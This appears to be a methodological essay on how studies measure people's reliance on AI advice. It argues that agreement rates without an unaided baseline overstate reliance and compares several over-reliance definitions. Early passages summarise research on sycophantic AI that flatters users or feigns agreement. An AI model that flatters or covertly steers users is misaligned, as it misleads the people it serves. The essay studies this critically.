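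Suppose 100 people each tell a model something false. The model agrees with 64 of them and corrects the other 36, and nobody changes their mind. People's final views match the model's in 64% of cases. In the 64 cases where the model was wrong, everyone agreed with it, so the usual over-reliance rate would be 100% even though the model influenced no one. The 1/b calculation fails here unless b accounts for the person's answer already being in the model's input. Asking the model the same question again without the person's opinion would show how far its answer had moved toward theirs.

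Distinctive wording has the same problem. An unusual phrase that appears in both the model's reply and the user's essay is good evidence of copying only if the user didn't type it first.

It would be just as wrong to assume that a model has no influence on someone it agrees with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this by varying the advice people received. In one study, 804 participants considered hypothetical conflicts between people and read an AI response that either affirmed their actions or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Affirming replies made people less willing to repair the conflict. Someone who already felt in the right might have kept that opinion either way, but apologised after a less flattering conversation.

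Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also included people who had no conversation with an AI. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat with an ordinary AI, chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chat.

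In the transcripts, the ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning than if it opposed it. Yet chatting with this AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic AI had less of this effect, and choices after talking to it did not differ detectably from choices without a chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the ordinary AI would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

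Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary AI gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. In support of this, they found that it made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. These are averages over many tasks, so some people may still have become more extreme. But the results show that a model can mostly agree with people and still move them away from their original view.

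A friendly manner can also make a model seem to agree when it doesn't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) distinguishes how agreeable a model sounds from the positions it takes, and warns that a model could appear to share a user's views while arguing against them. A researcher who coded only the tone of such a conversation would record agreement and miss an attempt to change the user's mind.

When researchers can't vary the advice and the AI's answers are too common for a match to be strong evidence of reliance, they need another way to estimate how often people would reach those answers without help. They can use an unaided comparison group, like the participants who had no chat. They can also have the same people judge the same cases with and without advice, if enough time passes for them to forget their earlier answers. Researchers can also predict people's unaided choices from other information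 about them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's answers when asked which way they were leaning significantly predicted what they chose without AI in 29 of the 30 tasks.

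## How often published studies treat agreement as reliance

No survey appears to have counted how many studies report agreement as reliance. The closest is a review by Raees and Papangelis, who recorded which measures each of 22 experiments used. Their numbers describe those experiments well enough, but their selection rules excluded many of the studies we would most want to count.

### What a review of 22 experiments can tell us

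Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus and the ACM Digital Library for work published since 2018 and got 729 results. They kept 22 studies, all peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance from people's behaviour. They excluded studies that measured reliance only by accuracy, agreement or switching.

| What they counted | Experiments, of 22 | What the number leaves open |
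|---|---|---|
| Traditional view, which ignores the unaided answer | 10 | Whether the researchers had unaided answers they could have used |
| Agreement fraction reported | 8 | Whether any conclusion rests on it |
| Over-reliance measure reported | 13 | Whether the measure uses a first answer |
| Answer-first design | 20 | Whether the measure of reliance uses the first answers |

All eight experiments that report an agreement fraction also report a measure based on the first answer, so counting them doesn't show how often studies treat agreement as reliance. Seven report a switch fraction, and the eighth reports RAIR and RSR, the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The count also partly reflects one team's habits, because five of the eight share two authors, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju.

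The 13 are harder to interpret because the review defines over-reliance in two ways. The main text defines it as when people "blindly agree with incorrect advice", which doesn't require them to answer before seeing the advice. The appendix defines it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of times their first answer differed from the AI's.

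We can narrow this down using the lists of measures. Nine of the 13 experiments report no switch fraction, RAIR or RSR. Two of those nine showed the advice from the start in every condition, so they had no first answers to use. Two more, the maze experiments and the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues, measured over-reliance by agreement with wrong advice. So between four and nine of the 22 used an agreement-based over-reliance rate without reporting any of those three measures.

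The figure of 20 answer-first experiments is probably too high because it includes the maze and meal studies, which did not ask all their participants for a first answer.

These numbers don't show what share of the whole literature treats agreement as reliance. Dividing by 729 would be meaningless, because most of those results were not experiments of the right kind. Dividing by 22 probably understates how common the practice is, because the review excluded every study that reported only agreement. The review also excluded studies that reported only switching, which has the opposite effect. But agreement is much easier to measure than switching, so agreement-only studies are likely to be the larger group.

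Other surveys have different aims. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), by Lai and colleagues, summarises the tasks, AI assistance and evaluation metrics in over 100 papers with human participants, and calls for common frameworks so that researchers can build on each other's results. Its scope is much broader than the 22 papers, but a list of metrics doesn't show what researchers concluded from them. According to Raees and Papangelis, a 2024 survey by Eckhardt and colleagues covers research on reliance up to 2023 but includes little work on appropriate reliance. Another 2026 review, by Raees and other colleagues, looks at the participants and tasks in these experiments.

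### Measures with "reliance" in their names

Campagner and colleagues list twelve published metrics and mark four as measures of agreement that ignore the person's first decision. They say researchers have used these four extensively to quantify trust and reliance, although the metrics "actually measure agreement".

One of the four is the agreement fraction. Another, the *reliance rate*, counts decisions consistent with the system over a set number of consecutive trials. A third, *appropriate reliance*, from Brachman and colleagues (2022), is the share of correct recommendations that the person agreed with. A researcher looking for an established measure of reliance could easily pick either of the last two because of its name.

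The fourth, *failure detection*, divides the percentage of wrong recommendations that people disagreed with by the percentage of right recommendations they disagreed with. Suppose a doctor never sees the AI's recommendations and correctly reads 95% of films that have two possible readings, whether or not the AI gets them right. The doctor disagrees with 95% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which gives a very good score of 19.

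Even measures that use the first answer can have the same name but different definitions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, and defines over-reliance as the share of these in which the person switched. *AI, Take the Wheel*, the study of question-answering teams, calculates over-reliance as a share of the cases where the team started with the right answer.

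Suppose a doctor reads 100 films, each with two possible answers. Initially, the doctor and the AI are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, with the AI right on 12 and the doctor right on 8. The doctor keeps all the shared answers, and switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on two films.

| How over-reliance is defined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
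| Agreement with the AI among all its wrong answers | 12/18 | 67% |
| Switches to wrong advice among initial disagreements where the AI was wrong (*Adjust for Trust*) | 2/8 | 25% |
| Switches from right to wrong among all initial disagreements (the appendix formula) | 2/20 | 10% |
| Switches from right to wrong among all right first answers (*AI, Take the Wheel*) | 2/78 | 3% |

All four rates describe the same doctor on the same day. A survey that only counted papers reporting "over-reliance" would group them together, so an accurate count requires checking how each paper defines the term.

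The switch fraction has a milder version of this problem. Campagner and colleagues first define it as switches divided by initial disagreements, but later use the same name for switches divided by all recommendations. If the doctor also accepted six of the AI's twelve corrections, making eight switches in total, the first definition gives 40% (8 of 20 disagreements) and the second gives 8% (8 of 100 recommendations).

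### Agreement with no baseline

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether experiments make people over-rely on AI by giving them too many tasks in a row. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above every biography, and one prediction in each block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one sitting, and others did five at a time. Some also saw the words that had influenced the model.

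They measured over-reliance as the share of tasks "in which a participant agreed with a wrong AI prediction", and cited six papers to support their statement that this matched measures common in related work. Their statement is useful evidence because they know the field, but six examples are not enough to show how common the measure is.

For participants who did everything in one sitting, the fitted over-reliance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Nobody did the task without AI, so we can't tell how much of either figure was due to the AI's influence. If people spread their own errors evenly over the four wrong occupations, they would match a wrong prediction at most 25% of the time without it. The AI must have influenced many answers, unless misleading wording often led people and the model to the same wrong occupation.

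The increase is better evidence than the level, because Zhang and colleagues put the blocks in random order. Tired participants might have made more errors on their own, but if those errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, their unaided error rate would have had to rise by about 53 percentage points to produce a 13-point increase in matches. Participants also spent less time on each task as they went on. These results fit growing dependence on the AI, though the sample was small, and over-reliance fell slightly among people who did short sessions without explanations.

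Zhang and colleagues rightly suspected that study design could produce over-reliance, and they varied session length. But measuring reliance by agreement can make people appear over-reliant in sessions of any length.

More recent papers have kept the practice. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measure appropriate reliance by "the correctness of the participant's final decision". They correctly point out that when a task has two options and the advice is fixed, this equals the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, because people can only be right by agreeing with correct advice or overriding wrong advice. But participants who saw only the overall recommendation were right on 62% of listings, and someone who never looked at the recommendation and judged 62% correctly would get the same score for appropriate reliance.

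*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a study in which 80 people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten. No group answered without the AI. One group saw only its predictions, and the others also saw an explanation from a language model, an explanation by an expert, or the AI's probabilities for each option.

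Participants agreed with 62.5% of the correct predictions when they saw only the prediction, and with 89.2% when they also saw the language model's explanation. The heading above this result reads "LLM Explanations Increase Both Reliance and Error Recovery". The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the 27-point difference is good evidence that the explanations changed answers, but it is less clear whether they increased reliance. The explanations also raised the share of wrong predictions that people corrected, from 27.5% to 47.5%. If people had simply become more willing to defer to the AI, we would expect that share to fall. The explanations may have helped people work through the questions for themselves.

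### Agreement beside a measure of switching

Many researchers who report agreement also report how often people switch to the AI's answer, which is much less misleading than reporting agreement alone. *Knowing About Knowing* says that it measures reliance "via two metrics", the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. But its measures of appropriate reliance leave out cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start, because these "do not clearly signal reliance on the system". The same objection applies to the agreement fraction, which includes those cases.

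*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes agreement and switching as "two widely used indicators" of reliance. Participants who predicted income with one AI agreed with it 86% of the time, and those who predicted reoffending with five AIs agreed with the majority 85% of the time. The switch fraction was 54% in the first group and 40% in the second. A reader who saw only the agreement rates would think the two groups responded similarly to advice.

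The researchers did not interpret higher agreement as greater reliance when no other indicator rose. If everyone followed that rule, reporting agreement alongside switching would cause few problems. But when a paper reports both as indicators of reliance, someone may later cite only the larger one.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measures how often people switch their decisions instead of using the agreement rate. Participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an AI assistant that argued the budget was too high, and then decided again. The researchers count a switch from approval to rejection as following the assistant. They note that measures of switching, unlike over-reliance rates, don't require a correct answer. Switching is therefore a more useful measure than over-reliance for choices such as budgets, where people can reasonably disagree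 about what is right.

### Unaided answers that the measure leaves out

Some studies have people work without AI but don't use their answers to measure reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a test, run before the LSAT study, in which 100 people each tried to find the missing panel in ten visual patterns. Twenty of them worked without AI and got 24.6% right. The paper compares their accuracy with that of the groups who had AI, but it doesn't use their answers to measure agreement or recovery.

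Comparing the agreement rate with the accuracy of people working alone helps show how much of the agreement came from the AI, which the agreement rate can't show by itself. People who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers. If people working alone would find 24.6% of those answers, the AI led people to about 79% of the ones they would otherwise have missed. People working alone may have done better on the puzzles the AI also got right. But even if all their correct answers were on those puzzles, which made up 60% of the total, they would have found only 41% of the AI's right answers, and the 79% would fall only to about 73%. So if the groups' puzzles were about equally hard, the high agreement in this study came mostly from the AI.

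The comparison also changes how to read the recovery rates. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw the language model's explanations, and 37.5% when they saw probabilities. People who had never seen the AI would get about a quarter of those puzzles right, or fewer if the AI failed on the harder ones. So the explanations group may have done worse than it would have alone, and the probabilities group better. But each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong predictions, so these differences could be due to chance.

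The same paper also reports a study in which 27 people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. The analysis of reliance in that study measures whether people switched to a recommendation that conflicted with their first answer, whereas "reliance" in the paper's other study means agreement with correct advice. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching.

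Some older studies also have unused baselines. At least two of the six papers that Zhang and colleagues cite for their measure, by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, had a group of people work without AI. The acceptance rates in *Beyond AI advice* show that researchers can use such a group as a baseline without asking anyone to answer twice.

### Why researchers keep using agreement

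The most obvious reason studies don't measure what people would have answered without AI is that it takes more participants or more of their time. Mishra and colleagues assigned 60 people to each of four displays, and a fifth group without AI would have raised the total from 240 to 300. Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice needs no extra people, but everyone must answer each case twice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants made 50 predictions before advice and 50 after it, and the session took around 50 minutes.

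Agreement rates also use every case, whereas measures of switching use only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Campagner and colleagues object that the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR are harder to interpret and usually have wider confidence intervals than rates calculated from all cases. But the extra cases give a more precise estimate only of agreement, not of reliance.

Researchers also want to study AI as people use it at work, where the recommendation is often visible from the start. This is a good reason to avoid the answer-first design, but it doesn't justify leaving out an unaided group. People in that group never see the AI, so including them can't change how the others use it.

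Research teams also treat agreement as reliance so that they can compare their results with earlier work. Reviewers recognise a measure that earlier papers used, and each new study that adopts it gives the next team another paper to cite. But using the same formula doesn't make results comparable when the tasks have different baselines. Raees and Papangelis recommend standardising measures of appropriate reliance, which would help a great deal if the standard measure used people's unaided answers, but could entrench the problem if it didn't.

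Finally, for authors who define reliance as adherence to advice, agreement is the right measure by definition.

### Conclusions at risk

Treating agreement as reliance most undermines claims about how much people over-rely on AI. In the LSAT study, even the best-performing group corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong predictions, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* takes this as a sign of "substantial error masking", meaning that the explanations hid the AI's mistakes. But the questions were hard. People who saw only the predictions were right on 48.5% of them, even though the AI was right on 60%. A recovery rate of 47.5% would mean that the AI masked almost nothing if people working alone would have answered 45% of the AI's wrong cases correctly, but that it masked a lot if they would have answered 80% correctly. Without an unaided group, we can't tell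 which is closer to the truth.

Comparisons between kinds of people, such as novices and experts, are also at risk. The risk matters more when a system uses such comparisons to decide how to treat its users. In a 2025 experiment, one of the 22, Swaroop and colleagues studied how to personalise AI assistance using each person's over-reliance rate. A system that used an agreement-based rate for this might show extra warnings to novices who ignore the AI and none to experts it misleads.

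Claims based on the records of systems already in use are the hardest to check. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited crowd workers, and only one recruited people who would use such a system in their job. A hospital's own logs are more realistic, but they usually contain no answers that doctors gave without the AI's advice. An acceptance rate of 90% in those logs therefore wouldn't support a vendor's claim that doctors find its product useful, or a critic's claim that they have stopped thinking.

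Incident records have a different weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They defined over-reliance as relying on an AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation, and counted an incident when all three models labelled it that way. The number of these incidents grew as more people used AI, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade to 2025.

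This definition is based on whether people checked the AI's output, which is closer to what we want to know about oversight than whether they agreed with it. But a case enters the database only after something has gone wrong. It won't include a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without looking at the film, or one who catches the AI's mistake in time. The reports can show that people sometimes fail to check an AI's output and that the consequences can be serious, but not how often people skip the check or how many of the same mistakes they would have made without the AI.
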